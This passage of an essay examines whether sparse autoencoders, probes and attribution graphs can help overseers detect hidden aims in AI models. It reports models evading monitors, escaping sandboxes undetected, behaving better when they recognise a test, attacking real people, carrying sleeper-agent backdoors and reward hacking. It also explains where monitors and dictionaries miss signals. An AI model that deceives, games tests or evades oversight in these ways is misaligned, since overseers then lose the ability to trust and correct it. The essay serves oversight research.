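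The answers require different kinds of evidence. A latent can serve as an alarm for deception if it is active when the model deceives and inactive otherwise, whether or not the model uses it. Overseers need Use to find out whether good behaviour depends on the model representing that it is being tested, because that representation may not affect what the model does. They need a complete account to be sure that they have missed nothing, and neither premise provides one. A dictionary could lack a latent that matters even if the model uses every latent in it.

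### Why behaviour has become a weaker guide

If developers could answer these questions from a model's behaviour, they would have little need to look inside it. They do rely heavily on behaviour, and commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading the other's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system *monitorable* to the degree that such evidence reveals what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

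AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Monitors have less to read when models can work out more without writing, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures from tests of this ability. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

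Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In another test, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

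OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and training on text that other models wrote can both improve control over writing. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but their improvement suggests that models' written reasoning will become less useful to a monitor.

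Models may also recognise tests, which is a separate problem. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Considering this need not change what a model does, but in one case it seems to. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. If the result is right, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence about what the model does elsewhere.

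Asking a model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem either. During one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

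Behaviour is still useful evidence despite these limits. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But the limits strengthen the case for evidence that a model cannot control as easily as its own text.

### Changing a latent

The most direct test of Use is to change a latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the latent's label predicts. Researchers have to do this carefully, because an SAE never rebuilds the activity perfectly. Write the activity as

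h = Dz + d + e

where e is the error that the reconstruction leaves. If researchers change the latents from z to z′ and pass Dz′ + d to the next layer, they also delete e, and the deletion might cause whatever happens next. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = Dz′ + d + e = h + D(z′ − z)

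Their other controls include edits of the same size that should have no particular effect, and measurements of behaviour that the edit should not change.

PISCES, a method for removing a model's knowledge of a topic such as biological toxins, is a good example of successful editing. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method first finds SAE latents whose labels match the topic. It then runs parts of the model's weights through the SAE, picks out the parts that contribute to these latents, and rebuilds them with the latents' coefficients set to negative values. The edited models' accuracy on the topic fell almost to chance, but they kept their general abilities. The edits were also more specific than those made by competing methods.

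Randomly chosen latents would be unlikely to have this effect, so the labels must have identified something the model depends on when it answers questions about the topic. The result is weaker evidence that these latents are the model's own units. The edit makes the latents negative, which never happens in a standard SAE, so it puts the model into a state that the SAE cannot represent. Barez and colleagues also warn that certain prompts may still elicit some of the knowledge.

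An intervention can also help show whether a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's behaviour depended on signs that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed its awareness of the test by adding a pattern called a steering vector to its activity, then examined how it behaved. This is more informative than counting how often the model mentions a test, because it measures how much the behaviour changes. It doesn't show how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its decisions, but Barez and colleagues present it as useful even without a full explanation.

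### Influence without a role

Successful steering establishes that a pattern *can* influence behaviour. It's tempting to conclude that the pattern normally does so, but a small network shows why this doesn't follow. The network has three neurons, A, B and C, and judges whether statements are true. A is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. C has the same values, and the output depends on it. B is 0 for every ordinary statement, although the output is very sensitive to it:

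output = C + 2B

A researcher who looks for a "truth direction" might choose the sum A + B, which detects truth perfectly because it equals 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. To test whether the network uses this sum, the researcher takes a true statement and lowers A and B by 1 each, which changes the sum to −1.

| Statement | A | B | C | A + B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
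| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| True, after the edit | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The output changes from "true" to "false", as expected from the label. But the network never uses this direction when it classifies a statement, because A has no effect on anything and B never varies until the researcher changes it. The network normally uses C, which still has the value for a true statement after the edit.

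Makelov and colleagues identified this problem in 2024, and Lamsiyah and colleagues use it to distinguish useful edits from explanations. Editing the parts separately would expose the problem here, because changing A alone does nothing. Checking whether the edited activity resembles anything that ordinary text produces would also expose it, because B is never −1 without an edit.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because removing a latent that a model uses may change nothing if the model has a backup route. Physiologists face similar difficulties when they disturb a brain circuit. An edit that works by an unusual route may be good enough if the goal is only to prevent a behaviour, but it would mislead someone trying to learn why a model behaved well in a test.

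### Attribution graphs

Intervening on one latent at a time tests Use. The AI version of Realisation is about how the latents fit together. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that represents this as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the latents active for a particular text, mostly those of a cross-layer transcoder, and its arrows show how much each contributes to later latents and finally to the next token.

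Transcoders don't imitate a layer perfectly, so the graph needs extra points for their errors. Suppose that three earlier labelled latents add 2, 0.5 and −0.5 to the weighted sum of a later latent, and the error adds 1, for a total of 3. If the later latent has a threshold of 2.5, the labelled latents would not activate it without the error, which has no label. Including the error makes the sum correct and shows a reader which parts of the explanation are missing.

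The arrows are hypotheses about the model. Researchers check them by changing an earlier latent in the real model and measuring whether the later ones respond as the graph predicts. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that attribution helps select candidates for such tests but cannot replace the tests. They are especially important for cross-layer transcoders, which can skip steps the model takes.

A graph that passes its checks is the closest thing in AI research to evidence for Realisation, because it covers both the parts and their organisation. But this evidence is narrow, because most current methods of this kind explain how a model produced one particular token, whereas an agent that hides an aim may do so over thousands of tokens. Barez and colleagues also say that training cross-layer transcoders for a nine-billion-parameter model takes thousands of GPU hours, and the models that overseers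 worry about most are far larger.

### Audits of real and planted aims

An audit is a better test of what interpretability contributes to oversight, because the auditors don't know in advance which latent to change. But nobody knows which hidden aims a real model has, so nobody can check the auditors' answers. Marks and colleagues got around this in 2025 by using further training to give a model a hidden goal, then asking teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The researchers could also compare techniques, because the teams used different ones.

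This kind of exercise is valuable because the answer is known, so the team's conclusion can be judged right or wrong, and a plausible label on a latent is not enough. But crediting a dictionary with a success also requires knowing how well auditors do without it. If a team finds the goal by reading the training data or questioning the model, the dictionary wasn't necessary, though it may still make the search faster or more reliable. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops gradually. Barez and colleagues reasonably describe the audit as a proxy for the real task.

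Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigating models. The agents did about as well by choosing prompts and studying the responses. The result doesn't carry over directly to sparse dictionaries, but they also have to give auditors an advantage over prompting alone.

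Developers have also begun to report internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

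That criterion is much closer to Use than AISI's figure of 96%, which counts every run in which the model considered the possibility of a test. One would expect a drop like the one from 96% to 43% if a model often notices a test without acting on it, although the two figures come from different tests. cheema objects that the card contains almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge who connects a thought to a choice is still interpreting a correlation. Suppressing the awareness, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would measure the effect. An experiment like peralice's, which needed no access to the model's activity, would also measure it, but more crudely.

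### Comparisons with simple probes

Overseers who already know what property they are looking for can use a probe, which is simpler than a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of the activity, that researchers train on labelled examples. The simplest kind uses as its weights the average activity for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher value than a random example without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

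Probes have had their most striking success with models known as sleeper agents. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. Yet MacDiarmid and colleagues found that linear probes could predict from the model's internal activity whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear, with an AUROC above 0.99. This is strong evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what its behaviour conceals, and it didn't require a dictionary.

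A dictionary therefore has to do better than a probe or do something a probe cannot. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple probes on the raw activity generally did at least as well as probes on SAE latents. Other researchers had reported an advantage for SAEs in classifying texts. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the methods SAEs were compared against.

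If the word that gives away a text's category is the tenth of a hundred tokens, a classifier that combines latents from all the tokens can find it, but one that sees only the raw activity at the last token may not. That difference comes from which tokens the classifier sees, so it isn't evidence about the dictionary's value. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes on raw activity combine information from all tokens, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this can't explain the whole disagreement, because the studies that favoured SAEs had also examined ways of combining tokens.

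Steering has produced a larger gap. In a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, with a score that combined the right language with a relevant answer, steering with the difference between average activities scored 84.5. The same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The comparison is imperfect because the best settings used different layers of the model. But SAEs are meant to isolate properties such as language, so scoring half as high as a subtraction is a poor result. Barez and colleagues add that instructing a model in the prompt often works better than changing its activity.

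The newest evidence from monitoring also favours probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three leading open models on three common tests of agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire built probes from a signal it computed as a difference between average activities on simple artificial coding examples. The probes caught cases that a monitor reading the written reasoning had missed, and they worked on tasks well outside their training examples. To check what the signal meant, Goodfire found the internet texts that activated it most, which included passages about cheating and about gaming a metric. Researchers label latents the same way, and the method works just as well without a dictionary. Goodfire sells interpretability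 tools, so it has an interest in the result.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong thing. A probe can detect only what someone has already thought of and has examples of, whereas a dictionary offers thousands of candidate features without needing labels. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploration and probes for targets that researchers have already identified. This is a good argument when it comes to hidden aims, since nobody has labelled examples of an aim that nobody suspects. But it means that SAEs should be compared with other ways of exploring, such as reading transcripts or running an automated auditor, and there is much less evidence about that than about classification.

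As of late 2026, probes have a better record than SAEs at detecting known properties, while SAEs have a plausible but mostly unproven advantage in finding unknown ones. Better dictionaries could change this comparison, although Vafaii and colleagues obtained only a small gain in classification.

### What a good reconstruction can leave out

A dictionary can only help people discover what it contains. Suppose the activity of one layer has a total variance of 200. The topic of the text accounts for 199, spread over many directions. The remaining 1 lies along a single direction u, where the activity is +1 when the model classifies its situation as a test and −1 when it doesn't. Each value occurs half the time. When the model finds a security flaw, a later layer uses only this number to determine whether the model reports the flaw or exploits it.

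A dictionary that covers all the topic directions but not u omits the only direction the decision depends on. It still reconstructs 199/200 of the variance, or 99.5%, which most researchers would consider an excellent result.

The training objective doesn't prevent this omission and may well encourage it. For a latent whose element has length 1 and doesn't overlap with the others, the SAE's loss is lowest when the latent equals its true value minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a latent that should be 14 for a strong topic becomes 13, while a latent that should be 1 for the test becomes 0. The penalty depends on how strong a pattern is, and nothing in the loss measures how much the pattern affects a later layer.

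The usual check on a reconstruction, which feeds it to the later layers and measures how much predictive accuracy is lost, could also miss the problem. The reconstruction's value along u is always 0, so the decision becomes a coin toss and the model loses one bit of predictive accuracy each time. If the decision comes up once in 10,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.0001 bits per token, too little to notice. Replacing the activity with an edited reconstruction also deletes the signal along u, so someone who changed a topic latent in this way might wrongly conclude that the topic controls the decision.

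The signal is still recoverable, because in this example it makes up the entire reconstruction error. Someone who suspected the model of reacting to tests could write pairs of texts that differ only in whether the situation is a test. Subtracting the activity for one from the activity for the other would cancel the topic and leave 2u, which is enough to build a probe. But this again requires suspecting the model first, and an overseer who had only the dictionary would have no reason to do so.

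*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a real example of a property that a probe can find but no single latent captures. The network it studies analyses signals from neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with matter. A probe predicted the size of the error in the estimate of a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed the tests for this property. The information may be spread over several latents rather than missing from the dictionary, but someone who checked the latents one by one would overlook it in either case.

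The estimate that 85% of V1's function was unexplained came from multiplying the share of neurons sampled by the share of their responses explained, which gave 15%. The 99.5% explained by SAEs measures something different. A model of V1 has to predict a neuron's response from the image, while an SAE receives the activity itself and only has to reconstruct it. An equivalent test for AI would be to use the latents and their labels to predict what the model does next in situations nobody has tried.

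The multiplication is still useful, because a latent adds nothing to an audit until somebody examines it. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that studies the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing wrong and declares the model safer. Those 1,000 latents would be 6% of a dictionary the size of the one O'Neill and Klindt trained for GPT-2 Small. The other 94% may include latents that have harmless labels but contribute to deception.

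Missing parts are also more dangerous in an audit than in physiology. If V1's unsampled neurons turned out to behave like the sampled ones, the 85% estimate would have been too pessimistic, but the error would have been harmless. Overseers can't assume that the unexamined part of a model resembles the rest, because a hidden aim might be active only in rare situations, and SAEs recover rare features worst. Researchers who report that they "found no sign of deception" should therefore say where they looked. Barez and colleagues suggest wording that specifies, for example, that the search covered only the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

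### Analysing the weights

Some of these problems arise because the same activity can feed different computations, as it does in the two clock networks. Their weights differ, so one alternative to a dictionary of activity is to break the weights down into simple parts. Each part reads one pattern and writes another:

W = Σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is the pattern that part i reads and uᵢ is the pattern it writes. Two parts are enough to describe the clock network's quarter turn, which takes the activity (x, y) to (−y, x). One reads the first neuron and writes its value to the second. The other reads the second neuron and writes the negative of its value to the first. This description is correct for any time, unlike the twelve-entry table.

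Decomposing W is also underdetermined. For any two perpendicular patterns v₁ and v₂ of length 1, the parts add up to the same W if each part writes whatever the layer would produce from the pattern it reads. There are infinitely many such pairs, just as there were infinitely many uncorrelated filters for natural images, so choosing between them requires a further criterion, such as using as few parts as possible for each input. Researchers must then ask whether the criterion picks out the parts that matter in the model, as they already do with SAEs. But every one of these decompositions describes the computation correctly, whereas a dictionary of activity may not describe it at all.

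PISCES is a compromise between the two approaches, since it uses a dictionary learned from activity to take apart the weights. A more radical option is to train models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each part has only a few connections to trace. According to Barez and colleagues, this sparsity reduces performance somewhat, though larger models can recover the loss, and it remains unclear whether the approach can lead to a complete understanding. It also doesn't help with models already in use, which have dense weights.

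### Whether understanding makes AI safer

Barez and colleagues, whose survey centres on this question, argue that many researchers take the connection between understanding and safety for granted, although it is "largely untested". They conclude that interpretability is "not a panacea" and should be one layer of protection alongside behavioural tests, monitoring and safety training. But they expect it to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

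"Largely untested" doesn't mean "false", and the sleeper agents show that internal evidence can be decisive. But an SAE or a transcoder is a stand-in for the model, so failing to find a deceptive mechanism in it doesn't guarantee that the model has none. Even careful work on small networks has needed repeated correction. When Chughtai and colleagues explained how a network had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues later found both incomplete and proposed a broader one. These networks were small enough to study exhaustively, and they had not learned to conceal anything.

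Interpretability researchers disagree about how much this matters. Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability think partial understanding is enough to make models safer, and will use any method that works on a measurable task. Supporters of ambitious interpretability reply that only a complete account can rule out a hidden failure. The evidence so far supports the pragmatists on detecting a known kind of deception and on testing whether good behaviour depends on the model being tested, because probes and steering have made progress on both without a full explanation. The ambitious side is right that these tools can't establish that nothing was missed, but it doesn't yet have a method that can do so for models of the size people use.

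The connection is untested, but a study could test it using many models with different hidden aims, some planted and some that had developed in ordinary training. Three groups of equally skilled auditors would examine the models, one with access to a dictionary, one with access to probes, and one with access only to the models' behaviour. The study would measure how many aims each group found, how many false alarms it raised, and how often it cleared a model that it should have stopped.
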